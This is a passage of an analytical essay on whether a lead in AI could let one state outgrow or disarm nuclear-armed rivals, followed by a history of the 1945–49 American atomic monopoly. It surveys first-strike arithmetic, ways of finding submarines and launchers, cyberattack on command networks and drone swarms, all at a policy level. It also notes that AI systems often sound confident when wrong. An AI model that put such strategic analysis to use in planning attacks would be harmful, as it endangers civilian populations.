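METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Employees who used the best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. The difference between 12 and 2 is a reason not to use claims about productivity in the lead model. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

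At twice the ordinary pace, a three-month lead is worth six months of ordinary progress. That is a useful commercial advantage, but much less than the 2.5 years in the tenfold example. The figure also applies to progress in AI, not directly to progress in physics or weapons.

METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. Anthropic may be pulling ahead, but METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Suppose a leader starts three months ahead and improves at 1.9 times the old pace while its rivals improve at 1.4 times. After a year, it would be ahead by nine months of progress at the old pace. The rivals would need about six and a half months to cover that distance.

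### Widening a lead without fighting

The most direct way to widen a lead is to use the best AI for AI research and keep it from everyone else. But a company that does not sell its best model earns less, and may fall behind competitors that sell theirs and spend the money on chips. A government can avoid this problem by paying for the work with taxes. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who disagreed with Kokotajlo about companies, accepted that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily.

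A leader can also slow its rivals down. Kokotajlo lists lobbying for rules that keep competitors out as one way to lengthen a lead, and governments can restrict chips. Rivals may respond with their own controls or even sabotage. If restrictions lengthened the American lead from three months to nine, they would triple its value at any given pace of progress.

Amodei has called for AI companies to slow down so that safety work can catch up. He wants democracies to have as large a lead as possible because he thinks the size of their lead limits how much they can slow down. A country that is six months ahead and stops for four has a two-month lead left. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian argues that inflated fears about China would make any lead seem too small.

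### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Economic growth might give a country a decisive strategic advantage that a short technological lead cannot. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which describes itself as speculative, asks whether the country that leads in AI could gain such an advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. It considers only the economics and sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force.

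The United States' economy is roughly a third the size of all other economies combined. If a country in that position doubled its output every year while the others grew by 3%, its size relative to theirs would rise by a factor of 2/1.03, or about 1.94, each year. Its relative size would have to triple for it to draw level, which would take log 3 / log 1.94, or about 1.7 years. After five years, the country would account for about 90% of world output.

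This assumes that the others keep growing at only 3%. If they start doubling every year too, the shares stop changing. The leader's share of world output would rise from 25% to only about 28% if the others started three months later, and to about 39% if they started a year later. To match everyone else's combined output, the leader would have to be the only one growing that fast for the full 1.7 years, which is much longer than any measured gap between AI developers.

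If growth kept accelerating, the same short delay would produce a growing gap in size, as with the two cars. An economy that doubles every year is about 19% larger than one following the same path three months behind. If they double every month, the leader is eight times as large, because it has had three more doublings. A country that began at a third of the others' combined size would then produce nearly three times as much as they did, even if they followed the same path three months later.

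No large economy has grown at close to these rates. China, the best-known case of rapid growth, grew about 10% a year for some three decades, doubling roughly every seven years, and it could copy technology from elsewhere. Faster growth would have to come from AI workers and robots whose numbers could multiply much faster than a human population. The physical economy could then grow about as fast as factories and robots could build more of themselves, if they could get the inputs.

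Energy is one such input. To draw level in 1.7 years, the country in the example has to become 3.2 times as productive. If American electricity use rose in proportion, the United States would need about 9,000 more terawatt-hours a year, nearly as much as China generates. Solar panels covering the whole country would supply only about a hundred times the energy that Americans now use. If the economy kept doubling every year at today's energy use per dollar, it would reach that limit in under seven years.

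Growth does not always need proportionally more energy. AI could design better medicines and more efficient engines, and software takes little energy to copy. But when something becomes very cheap to produce, its price usually falls, and producing more of it adds less to the value of output. Even if software were nearly free, people would still need energy to build houses and smelt steel.

Chips are a tighter constraint in the first two years, because a new factory for advanced chips usually takes at least that long to build. Most of the early growth would have to come from existing factories. Many of the best are in Taiwan, and the most advanced depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. AI might find ways to get more from each chip, but rivals could use the same methods once they learned them.

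New mines can take more than ten years to open. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which go into the magnets of electric motors. Substitutes and recycling would help, but they would also need new plants. Each of these limits makes it harder for very fast growth to start suddenly, though none rules it out forever.

Trade also makes it harder to assume that everyone else grows at 3%. A country that doubles its output every year would want far more imported materials and machines than slowly growing suppliers could provide. Buying from them would raise their incomes and give them reasons to expand, and selling them AI services would speed up their growth directly. If the leader refused to sell those services, its suppliers could withhold the materials and machines it needs.

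Slower growth would avoid many of these shortages but take longer. If the country in the example grew at 20% a year, twice China's rate during its boom, and the others stayed at 3%, it would need about seven years to catch up. During that time it would have to keep rivals from buying, copying or rediscovering the technology behind its growth.

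## Whether one actor could disarm nuclear-armed rivals

A country that tried to outgrow the rest of the world would need years, and its rivals would still have their nuclear weapons at the end. Those rivals have a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after any first attack. An attacker could remove that ability by destroying the weapons before launch, blocking the order to fire, or shooting down the missiles in flight.

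Some writers on AI think a country with a big enough lead could disarm its nuclear-armed rivals, but many specialists in nuclear strategy doubt it. The political scientist James Fearon explains the reasons for doubt most fully in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection.

### The case for a decisive lead

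Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers that would fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, roughly the lead he thinks the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. The coalition beat Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

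Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition could advance without risking its own cities. Aschenbrenner argues that the advantage from superintelligence would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors. He thinks a lead of a few months might be enough if AI improves itself very quickly. This claim matters because the leading AI developers in 2026 were mostly months apart.

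Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, are more guarded. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", where a state can subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", where it can negate nuclear deterrence and do as it likes. A cyberweapon that wrecked a country's power and water systems would give subnuclear dominance. They suggest that a monopoly might come from sensors that expose submarines throughout the ocean, a way to pinpoint every mobile launcher, a missile shield, or something nobody has thought of yet, but they do not predict that any of these will work.

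Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND put "wonder weapons" first on a list of five security problems they expect from artificial general intelligence. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) gives the example of a "splendid first cyber strike" that leaves the victim unable to retaliate by cyberattack. The victim's nuclear missiles would still work, so this wonder weapon would give only subnuclear dominance.

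### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

An attacker who wanted to disarm Russia or China would have to find and track every missile submarine at sea and every truck-mounted launcher on land, then destroy them all at nearly the same time. One miss could be fatal, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours. Britain keeps its whole nuclear force on submarines.

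AI could help locate a rival's nuclear forces by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, has warned that sensors everywhere, paired with large-scale data analysis, may expose even moving targets. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes a proposed search that would use large constellations of radar and laser satellites to spot submarines, then underwater drones to follow them.

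Submarines are hard to find because the search area is tens of millions of square miles and radar hardly penetrates seawater. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Even then, it could not have destroyed them all at once. A worried government could also use decoys, or keep its submarines in waters it can defend. A colleague of Fearon's suggested putting them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where no foreign navy could follow.

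Mobile launchers look easier to find. States parade them in public, which provides plenty of pictures for training an AI system, and intelligence agencies probably have more satellite data than their analysts can read. The system wouldn't have to find a launcher's exact position, since an attacker could bombard a small area with nuclear weapons. But the defender can hide launchers under netting or in tunnels, build dummies and move the launchers faster. These measures are cheap and don't require good AI.

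### Missile defence

A missile shield would have to stop whatever survived the first strike. Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies intercepted about 99% of some 300 drones and missiles. The remaining 1% carried ordinary explosives and did little harm, but if all 300 had carried nuclear warheads, the same interception rate would have let three through.

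Long-range missiles are also much harder to stop. They travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and can reach the United States from Russia or China in under 30 minutes. They may come from several directions, surrounded by decoys. Winter-Levy said an American shield could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and thought it might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

AI might help tell warheads from decoys, but it would need reliable data on decoys, and rivals have good reason to falsify their tests. A country facing a very good missile shield can also deliver nuclear weapons in ways the shield would not stop. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean, partly because it worries about American missile defence. Fearon adds that a desperate state might smuggle weapons into the attacker's territory in advance.

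### Disabling command networks

An attacker could try to block the order to use the weapons rather than destroy them first. It would have to block every communication channel until it had destroyed the weapons by other means, because engineers would eventually restore the network. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, and the hardest to assess.

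The weaknesses that AI found in working encryption in 2026 add to the worry. The NSA's warning that December covered systems that support military command, although it did not mention nuclear weapons. But the best protections do not rely on those algorithms. States can keep the most important equipment disconnected from outside networks, and Fearon suggests adding printed tables of random codes. Such a one-time pad would resist any amount of computing, as long as nobody stole a copy.

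The American nuclear command network has well over a hundred separate parts, and some countries' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. An attack on a network like this might also trigger the retaliation it was meant to prevent. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister to open if they conclude that the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass launch authority down the chain if its leaders were dead or silent, and Russia reportedly still has it. North Korea announced in 2022 that an attack endangering its nuclear command would bring an automatic nuclear strike.

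### Mass drone attack

Aschenbrenner imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones slipping into a country, finding its nuclear forces and sabotaging them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons could knock out command centres and nuclear weapons especially quickly. Aschenbrenner's drones would have to get close to every target undetected and then act together.

In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and destroyed bombers at several airfields, so this kind of attack has already worked on a small scale. But the bombers were in the open at known bases. Hardened silos are much harder to destroy, and small flying drones cannot reach a submarine at sea. Guards can also add jamming and netting, as both armies have done in Ukraine.

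A large swarm would also be hard to keep secret. If each of a million drones had only a one-in-a-million chance of being found, independently of the others, the chance that somebody found at least one would be 63%. The defender could then put its forces on alert and send the submarines to sea.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

An attacker who is almost certain to destroy any single weapon can still be unlikely to destroy a whole arsenal. If the arsenal has 100 weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance against each, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

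| Weapons to destroy | Chance against each | How the outcomes are related | Chance that none survives | Average number surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | Independent | 37% | 1 |
| 100 | 99.9% | Independent | 90% | 0.1 |
| 300 | 99.9% | Independent | 74% | 0.3 |
| 100 | 99% | All succeed or all fail | 99% | 1 |

Missile defence would improve the attacker's odds. If it stopped nine in ten surviving missiles, the chance of any given weapon getting through would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of none getting through would rise from 37% to 90%. These figures hold only if each surviving launcher carries a single warhead. If a submarine with 200 warheads survived, the same defence would let about 20 through.

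The least realistic assumption is that the weapons fail independently of one another. All the defender's weapons need orders from the same command network, so a network failure could stop all of them from firing. Suppose a cyberattack has an even chance of silencing the network until the attacker has destroyed every weapon. In the first example, the chance of avoiding retaliation would then rise from 37% to 68%, because the cyberattack would work half the time and the attacker would still have a 37% chance the other half.

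The attacker can suffer a shared failure too. An AI system that mistakes one kind of decoy for a launcher will probably make the same mistake everywhere. If there is a 10% chance that the whole target list is badly wrong, no improvement in the missiles can raise the overall chance of success above 90%. The last row of the table shows the extreme case, in which a single cause determines whether all 100 weapons survive. The average is still one surviving weapon, but there is a 99% chance that none survive and a 1% chance that all 100 do.

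*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when such a first strike would break even. If π is the chance of success, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the attempt, the prize must be worth (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Without I, that is 1.7 times D when π is 37%, but only about a ninth of D when π is 90%. A ninth of the damage from a nuclear attack is still huge, and few leaders would weigh the loss of their cities against gains. But the formula does show why it matters so much how an actor could raise its chance of success from 37% to 90%.

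### Fearon on tests and countermeasures

Fearon doubts that anybody could know how likely a disarming strike is to succeed. Such a strike involves thousands of uncertain steps, and the attacker can't rehearse it against the real target. Engineers can improve an air traffic control system by watching it run every day, but a first strike happens once. Simulations would be only as reliable as the attacker's assumptions about the other side. An AI system might report a 99.9% chance of success, but its owner would have no good way to check that figure.

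Fearon also objects to debates in which AI can do anything the argument requires. If AI can see through every decoy, stop every missile and control foreign generals' minds, no policy makes sense. He therefore looks for limits that would hold even for a superintelligence, such as randomness. If a crew rolls a ten-sided die each night to choose one of ten shelters for its launcher, even the best forecaster would guess right only one time in ten. To be sure of destroying the launcher, the attacker would have to see it arrive or hit all ten shelters.

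Fearon argues that this is why wealth and conventional strength count for less against a nuclear-armed state. He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, but they have not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. AI that increased the richer side's wealth would presumably not change this.

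A leader would also struggle to threaten rivals with a capability that works only in secret. In his series on decisive advantage, Pimpale distinguishes such capabilities from those that work when everyone knows about them. An attacker who had found a hidden flaw in a rival's command network could exploit it or keep it secret, but could hardly bargain with it, because a threat would prompt the rival to look for the flaw. A huge fleet of satellites and interceptors could serve as a threat, because the rival might see it coming and still be unable to keep up.

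### Geist on the limits of computing

Edward Geist of RAND argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that more sensors and faster computers will not necessarily lift the fog of war. *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin's (2025) review of the book, gives two reasons. One is that data may be wrong, sometimes because an enemy has falsified it. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of how the enemy deceives, and the evidence for that theory may also be false.

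Geist's other reason is computational. Suppose sensors detect 300 objects and each could be a launcher or a decoy. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. That number matters because the analyst can't judge each object separately. Two sightings may be of the same truck, and a convoy can be recognised only as a group. More data rules out some combinations but also adds work, and the analyst has to finish before the launchers move.

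Lin points out that such results describe the worst case. Problems on real battlefields may be easier, and approximate answers often take far less computing. But approximation seems less useful for planning a disarming strike than for fighting an ordinary battle, since a method guaranteed to find at least half as many launchers as the best possible method could leave the other half intact.

The theory of which problems are hard is also less settled than it was in 2023. If the argument relies on NP-hard problems, it assumes that P ≠ NP, which is unproven. In the autumn of 2026, AI refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, though nobody has shown that the algorithm behind the refutation would help track launchers. Geist's point about false data is stronger, because no algorithm can recover a fact that the sensors never recorded.

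AI can also make the data worse. Geist thinks a "fog of war machine", a system that produces elaborate deceptions, could help deterrence survive, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Hendrycks and colleagues list the same machine among the weapons that might undermine deterrence. Both could be right, since the machine would help a defender hide launchers and an attacker hide preparations. But the defender has an advantage in deception because it can test decoys against its own sensors, while the attacker has to guess what it is looking at.

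In 1996 General Ronald Fogelman, the head of the US Air Force, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moves on the Earth's surface. That period has ended, and Russian and Ukrainian forces still waste ammunition on each other's decoys.

### Weisiger on genius and speed

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, considers war in general and argues that even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose, because armies avoid being predictable. Germany's plan for defeating France in 1940 looks brilliant in hindsight, but the Allies could have cut off and surrounded the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. AI might find the plan with the best odds, but that plan could still fail. A new military AI might also have blind spots that a motivated enemy could find.

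Weisiger is equally doubtful about speed. In the war in Ukraine, each innovation has led to countermeasures, from jamming to simple nets against drones. Systems that give one side an advantage become priority targets, so a fast AI-run army would keep losing machines, and how quickly factories replaced them would limit what the army could do.

This argument works well for long wars but is weaker for a disarming strike. If the strike lasted an hour, the attacker wouldn't need to replace its losses, and the victim would have no time to invent a counter. For the nuclear case, Weisiger relies on the claim that nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find. That has been true so far, but Aschenbrenner expects AI to change it.

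### Whether the defender can keep up

Fearon and Geist both expect the defender to respond in time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* is less sure, because missile submarines are slow to build and modify, but it says constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, at the risk of an arms race. Defenders may adapt land-based launchers sooner than submarine fleets, because netting and decoys take far less time to make than a new submarine.

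The defender also has to notice the danger. It could see a rival deploy thousands of new satellites or interceptors, but it might see nothing if AI let the rival extract more from data it already had. Winter-Levy thinks this could open more significant windows of vulnerability. The attacker would also face delays, since its generals would have to trust the new analysis, write plans around it and prepare thousands of steps. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute predicts that advantages in this contest between hiding and finding will be short-lived and hard to judge at the time.

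Pimpale gives the best recent answer to the sceptics, based on cost. He thinks countermeasures have worked because they were cheaper than the systems they defeated. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender must spend to stop them. He predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military equipment tenfold. The leader's interceptors might then cost $100,000 each, while a rival without good AI still paid $1 million per missile. The rival could no longer restore its deterrent by adding missiles.

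Decoys could reverse much of this. If each missile released nine decoys that the defence couldn't tell from the warhead, the defender would need ten interceptors per missile, which would again cost $1 million in total.

Pimpale's evidence for a tenfold cost cut is also thin. He uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and development makes up 28% to 48% of spending and administration another 21% or 22%. If AI made both free, the remaining costs would be 31% to 51% of the total, a two- to threefold saving. A tenfold cut would also require production costs to fall by about 70% to 80%. They might fall somewhat, because many aerospace parts are expensive mainly because of design and testing. But a country building tens of thousands of interceptors already spreads those costs over many units, so AI would save less on each one.

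Pimpale also thinks a strike could become easier for leaders to accept. More accurate missiles can use smaller warheads, which could reduce expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands. That estimate holds only if the strike works, since the crew of a surviving submarine would have no reason to show the same restraint when retaliating.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues that nuclear weapons only provide temporary protection, and that a state without comparable AI will eventually fail to keep its weapons safe. This may be right if the leader stays ahead for decades. But if rivals can match the leader's AI within months or a few years, they only need their weapons to protect them until then.

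### Partial success and fear

Nuclear strategists have long disagreed about whether destroying most of a rival's arsenal is worth anything. Many academics think a country gains little by destroying 90% of a large arsenal, since the rest could still ruin it. The American government has long favored damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Better targeting from AI would matter much more to a leader who held the second view. Against 300 weapons, a 95% success rate would leave an average of 15. No sane leader would accept that in peacetime, but one convinced that the other side was about to launch might prefer 15 incoming weapons to 300.

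Fearon considers a planned attack out of the blue unlikely. He worries more about reciprocal fear in a crisis, when each side has a reason to strike first because it thinks the other may. Two other contributors to the RAND collection, Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage, point out that this fear can arise even if no disarming capability exists, as long as a government believes its rival is about to get one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack.

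People may also trust AI too much. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that leaders under stress tend to prefer a machine's analysis to their own judgement, even though AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly decided that it was a malfunction. A later officer might not question a more impressive system.

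Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, connects this danger to how safe a country feels. People often overestimate new technologies during a period of hype, and overconfident users are less likely to catch errors. Governments that doubt their second strike have more reason than those that trust it to automate early warning or retaliation before AI is reliable. Horowitz admits that there is very little evidence yet on how armed forces will use AI in nuclear systems. If he is right, a country that boasts of being able to find its rivals' submarines could make itself less safe, even if the boast is false.

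## What the American nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949 achieved

No government has ever been able to disarm a nuclear-armed rival, so there is no record of how a government would use that ability. The nearest case is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which lasted from the summer of 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. During those years the Soviet Union could not respond to a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, although its army could have occupied most of Europe in retaliation.

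American leaders expected to benefit from the monopoly. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the committee advising on the bomb believed in June 1945 that the United States was three to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union in the plants needed to make one. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and President Truman thought they might later trade technical information for Soviet concessions.

### A small arsenal

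The United States had very few bombs until 1948. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives these totals:

| Year | Bombs | Combined yield (kilotons of TNT) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 |

Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures for the same years: 6, 11, 32, 110 and 235. Each is the average of the official totals for that year and the next, rounded up where necessary, so the two series probably describe the same stockpile at different times of year.

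In September 1945 the air force asked for at least 123 atomic bombs and ideally 466, when there was material for one or two, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog. The first joint war plan, in 1946, assumed 196 bombs for attacks on 20 Soviet cities. *The Early War Plans* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2012) explains that the planners had no reliable information about the stockpile, which then held nine bombs.

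Truman learned how weak the American position was only on 3 April 1947, when the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that controlled the bombs, handed him a short report. According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the number of bombs was left blank, and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, supplied it aloud. Truman then read that none of the bombs was assembled. The civilian teams that used to assemble them had broken up, and their military replacements were still in training.

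Aircraft and crews were also scarce. Moody reports in *Building a Strategic Air Force* (1995) that at the end of 1947 the air force had 32 bombers modified to carry atomic bombs, many of them worn out. Only six crews were fully qualified, though there were enough trained people to form another fourteen in an emergency. There were two teams to assemble the bombs. Accuracy was poor too. In a test at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, a specially chosen crew aimed at a battleship painted bright red, in perfect weather, and missed by several hundred metres, according to *Early Atomic Air* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2012).

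### What planners expected from an attack

By early 1949 the war plan, Trojan, required 133 atomic bombs for 70 Soviet cities, including eight for Moscow and seven for Leningrad. The bombers would not have made their first atomic strike until the ninth day of the war.

In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, a committee of senior officers (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) estimated that a planned atomic attack on the Soviet Union would reduce its industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, though not permanently. The attack could kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million. Fuel would soon run short, gradually weakening Soviet forces, but they would still be able to advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East. The committee did not expect the bombing to make the Soviet Union surrender, and thought it would make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight.

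These forecasts assumed that every bomb would reach its target area. The 1946 plan had allowed for losing up to 35% of the bombers. At that rate, if all the lost bombers went down before dropping their bombs, only about 86 of the 133 bombs would have arrived. The Soviet Union had also just lost some 27 million people, ten times the committee's highest estimate of deaths, in the war against Germany without giving up.

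The Joint Chiefs of Staff broadly agreed with the committee, although they considered its predictions about Soviet morale only informed opinion. Both groups thought the bomb extremely valuable because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly. But an attack that left the Soviet army free to overrun Western Europe would have fallen far short of what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

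### Eastern Europe

The United States wanted free elections in the countries the Soviet army had occupied. In September 1945 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, went to a conference of foreign ministers in London hoping that the bomb would make his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, easier to deal with. Molotov joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the conference ended without agreement. By the end of February 1948, when communists seized full control of Czechoslovakia, communist parties governed almost all of Eastern Europe.

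The historian Gar Alperovitz argued in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) that American leaders used the bomb on Japan partly to gain influence over Soviet policy in Eastern Europe, and that this had some effect. He pointed to Bulgaria, which postponed an election in August 1945 after Western protests. But it held the election in November with a single government list, so the delay achieved little. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, thinks the monopoly made Stalin more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, because he feared looking weak, and this fits Molotov's behaviour in London well.

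It is harder to say whether the bomb stopped Stalin from going further west. Winston Churchill claimed in 1949 that without it the communists would already have taken over Europe. Historians have found little evidence that Stalin planned to invade Western Europe in these years, but if the bomb had convinced him that an invasion was hopeless, he might never have ordered a plan.

Iran is the usual example of the monopoly's success. Soviet troops stayed past the agreed withdrawal date in March 1946 and left in May. Truman later said that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no trace of one. Stalin had also obtained the Iranian government's promise of an oil concession, which Iran's parliament later rejected.

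### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly if certain conditions were met. The original proposal, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, would have made an international body the owner of atomic weapons, uranium and the plants that made bomb material. These plants would be spread among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would know what it intended and have time to respond.

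Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added punishments for violators that no great power could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first. The UN's atomic commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

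Some historians, including Gregg Herken in *The Winning Weapon*, blame the failure of the Baruch Plan on its terms, which would have preserved the American monopoly for years while inspectors examined Soviet industry. Others doubt that Stalin would have accepted any plan, since his crash programme was already under way. The monopoly gave the United States something to offer, but it also made the Soviet Union unwilling to stop its own work while the Americans still had the bomb.

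### The Berlin blockade

In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin. The American nuclear monopoly had not deterred Stalin from starting the blockade. The United States and Britain supplied the city by air, and in July the United States sent 60 B-29s, the type of bomber that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, to Britain. Newspapers treated the deployment as an atomic threat, but none of the planes had the modifications needed to carry an atomic bomb.

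The military did not have custody of the bombs. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) describes a meeting on 21 July at which the defence secretary, James Forrestal, asked for custody of the whole stockpile. Truman replied that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Two days later he told his cabinet that he had refused the request.

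Stalin lifted the Berlin blockade in May 1949 without getting what he wanted. Some historians think fear of the bomb kept his forces from shooting down the transport planes. Harry Borowski, in *A Hollow Threat*, stresses how little the American bombers could have done. The disagreement is hard to settle because shooting at the planes would have risked war with the United States even without the bomb. Stalin may also have expected the airlift to fail in winter, in which case he at first had no reason to attack it.

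### Proposals for preventive war

Some people thought the United States should use the monopoly before it ended, but they did not all propose the same thing.

From 1945 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy and be ready to fight if it refused, though he hoped it would give way. In a talk at Westminster School in November 1948 he said the choices were war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission. Newspapers reported that he wanted an immediate attack, which he denied. In the 1950s he also denied ever having supported preventive war, but in a 1959 BBC interview he admitted having favoured threatening war and said that nobody should make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

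The evidence about the views of John von Neumann, the mathematician and military adviser, on attacking the Soviet Union is mostly second-hand. His best-known remark, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?", comes from an article that *Life* published in 1957, after his death. The article says that he had favoured an attack before the Soviet Union got the bomb, but it dates the remark to 1950, after the monopoly had ended.

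Churchill, then leader of the opposition, privately suggested to the American ambassador in April 1948 that the West should tell the Soviet Union to leave Berlin and eastern Germany or see its cities destroyed.

General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force from October 1948, argued for pre-emption in the remarks that Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes, although he has a reputation for wanting a preventive war. He said that he did not mean attacking Russia tomorrow, and compared the situation to seeing somebody swing a bat and hitting him before the blow landed. His predecessor, George Kenney, went further. Kenney thought the country was already at war and should reconsider its attitude to what he said people wrongly called preventive war. In 1950 the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the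 Soviet atomic bases in a week if ordered to.

Marc Trachtenberg found in *A Wasting Asset* that support for preventive war was surprisingly widespread in the American government and among its advisers, but no president came close to adopting the idea. Wellerstein quotes Truman in 1948 saying of Hiroshima and Nagasaki that he did not want to give such an order again, "ever". In September 1950, Truman told a national radio audience that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. There was also a military objection because, if the Harmon committee was right, an attack would have begun a long war with the Soviet army in Western Europe, and the countries the United States wanted to protect would have suffered most.

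Officials also thought they had more time than they did.

### How far forecasts of the Soviet bomb were wrong

Soon after Hiroshima, American scientists predicted that other countries could build a bomb in two to five years, according to Time's *Heads Up*. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union would need at least ten. Many people accepted his view, perhaps because he knew how much industry the American bomb had required.

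According to Moody, the Central Intelligence Agency predicted in December 1947 that the first Soviet bomb would come in 1953, or in 1951 at the earliest. Naval intelligence agreed. The air force's director of intelligence thought 1949 possible but 1951 more likely. His estimate was the closest of the three, although an early date also helped the air force defend its budget.

The official estimate barely changed as the Soviet test approached. On 1 July 1949, two months before the test, American intelligence still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. The CIA repeated that forecast on 20 September, three weeks after the Soviet Union had exploded its bomb. An American aircraft had already collected radioactive dust from the explosion over the Pacific, and Truman announced the news on 23 September. A government that relied on the most probable date and planned to use its advantage in the last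 year of the monopoly would have acted three years too late.

Pimpale extends the period of one-sided American power past the first Soviet test to the mid-1950s, because the Soviet Union still had few practical weapons and could not easily deliver them to the United States. The American stockpile grew to 299 bombs in 1950 and 1,169 in 1953, so American forces were far better prepared for a nuclear war after the monopoly than during it. President Eisenhower still rejected preventive war in 1953, remarking that there were not enough bulldozers to clear the bodies from the streets.

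### Two statistical studies of nuclear coercion

Four years and a handful of crises are too little evidence to tell whether the United States was unlucky or nuclear weapons are poor tools for coercion. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined about 210 military threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour. They counted a threat as successful if the target met the demands without a major fight.

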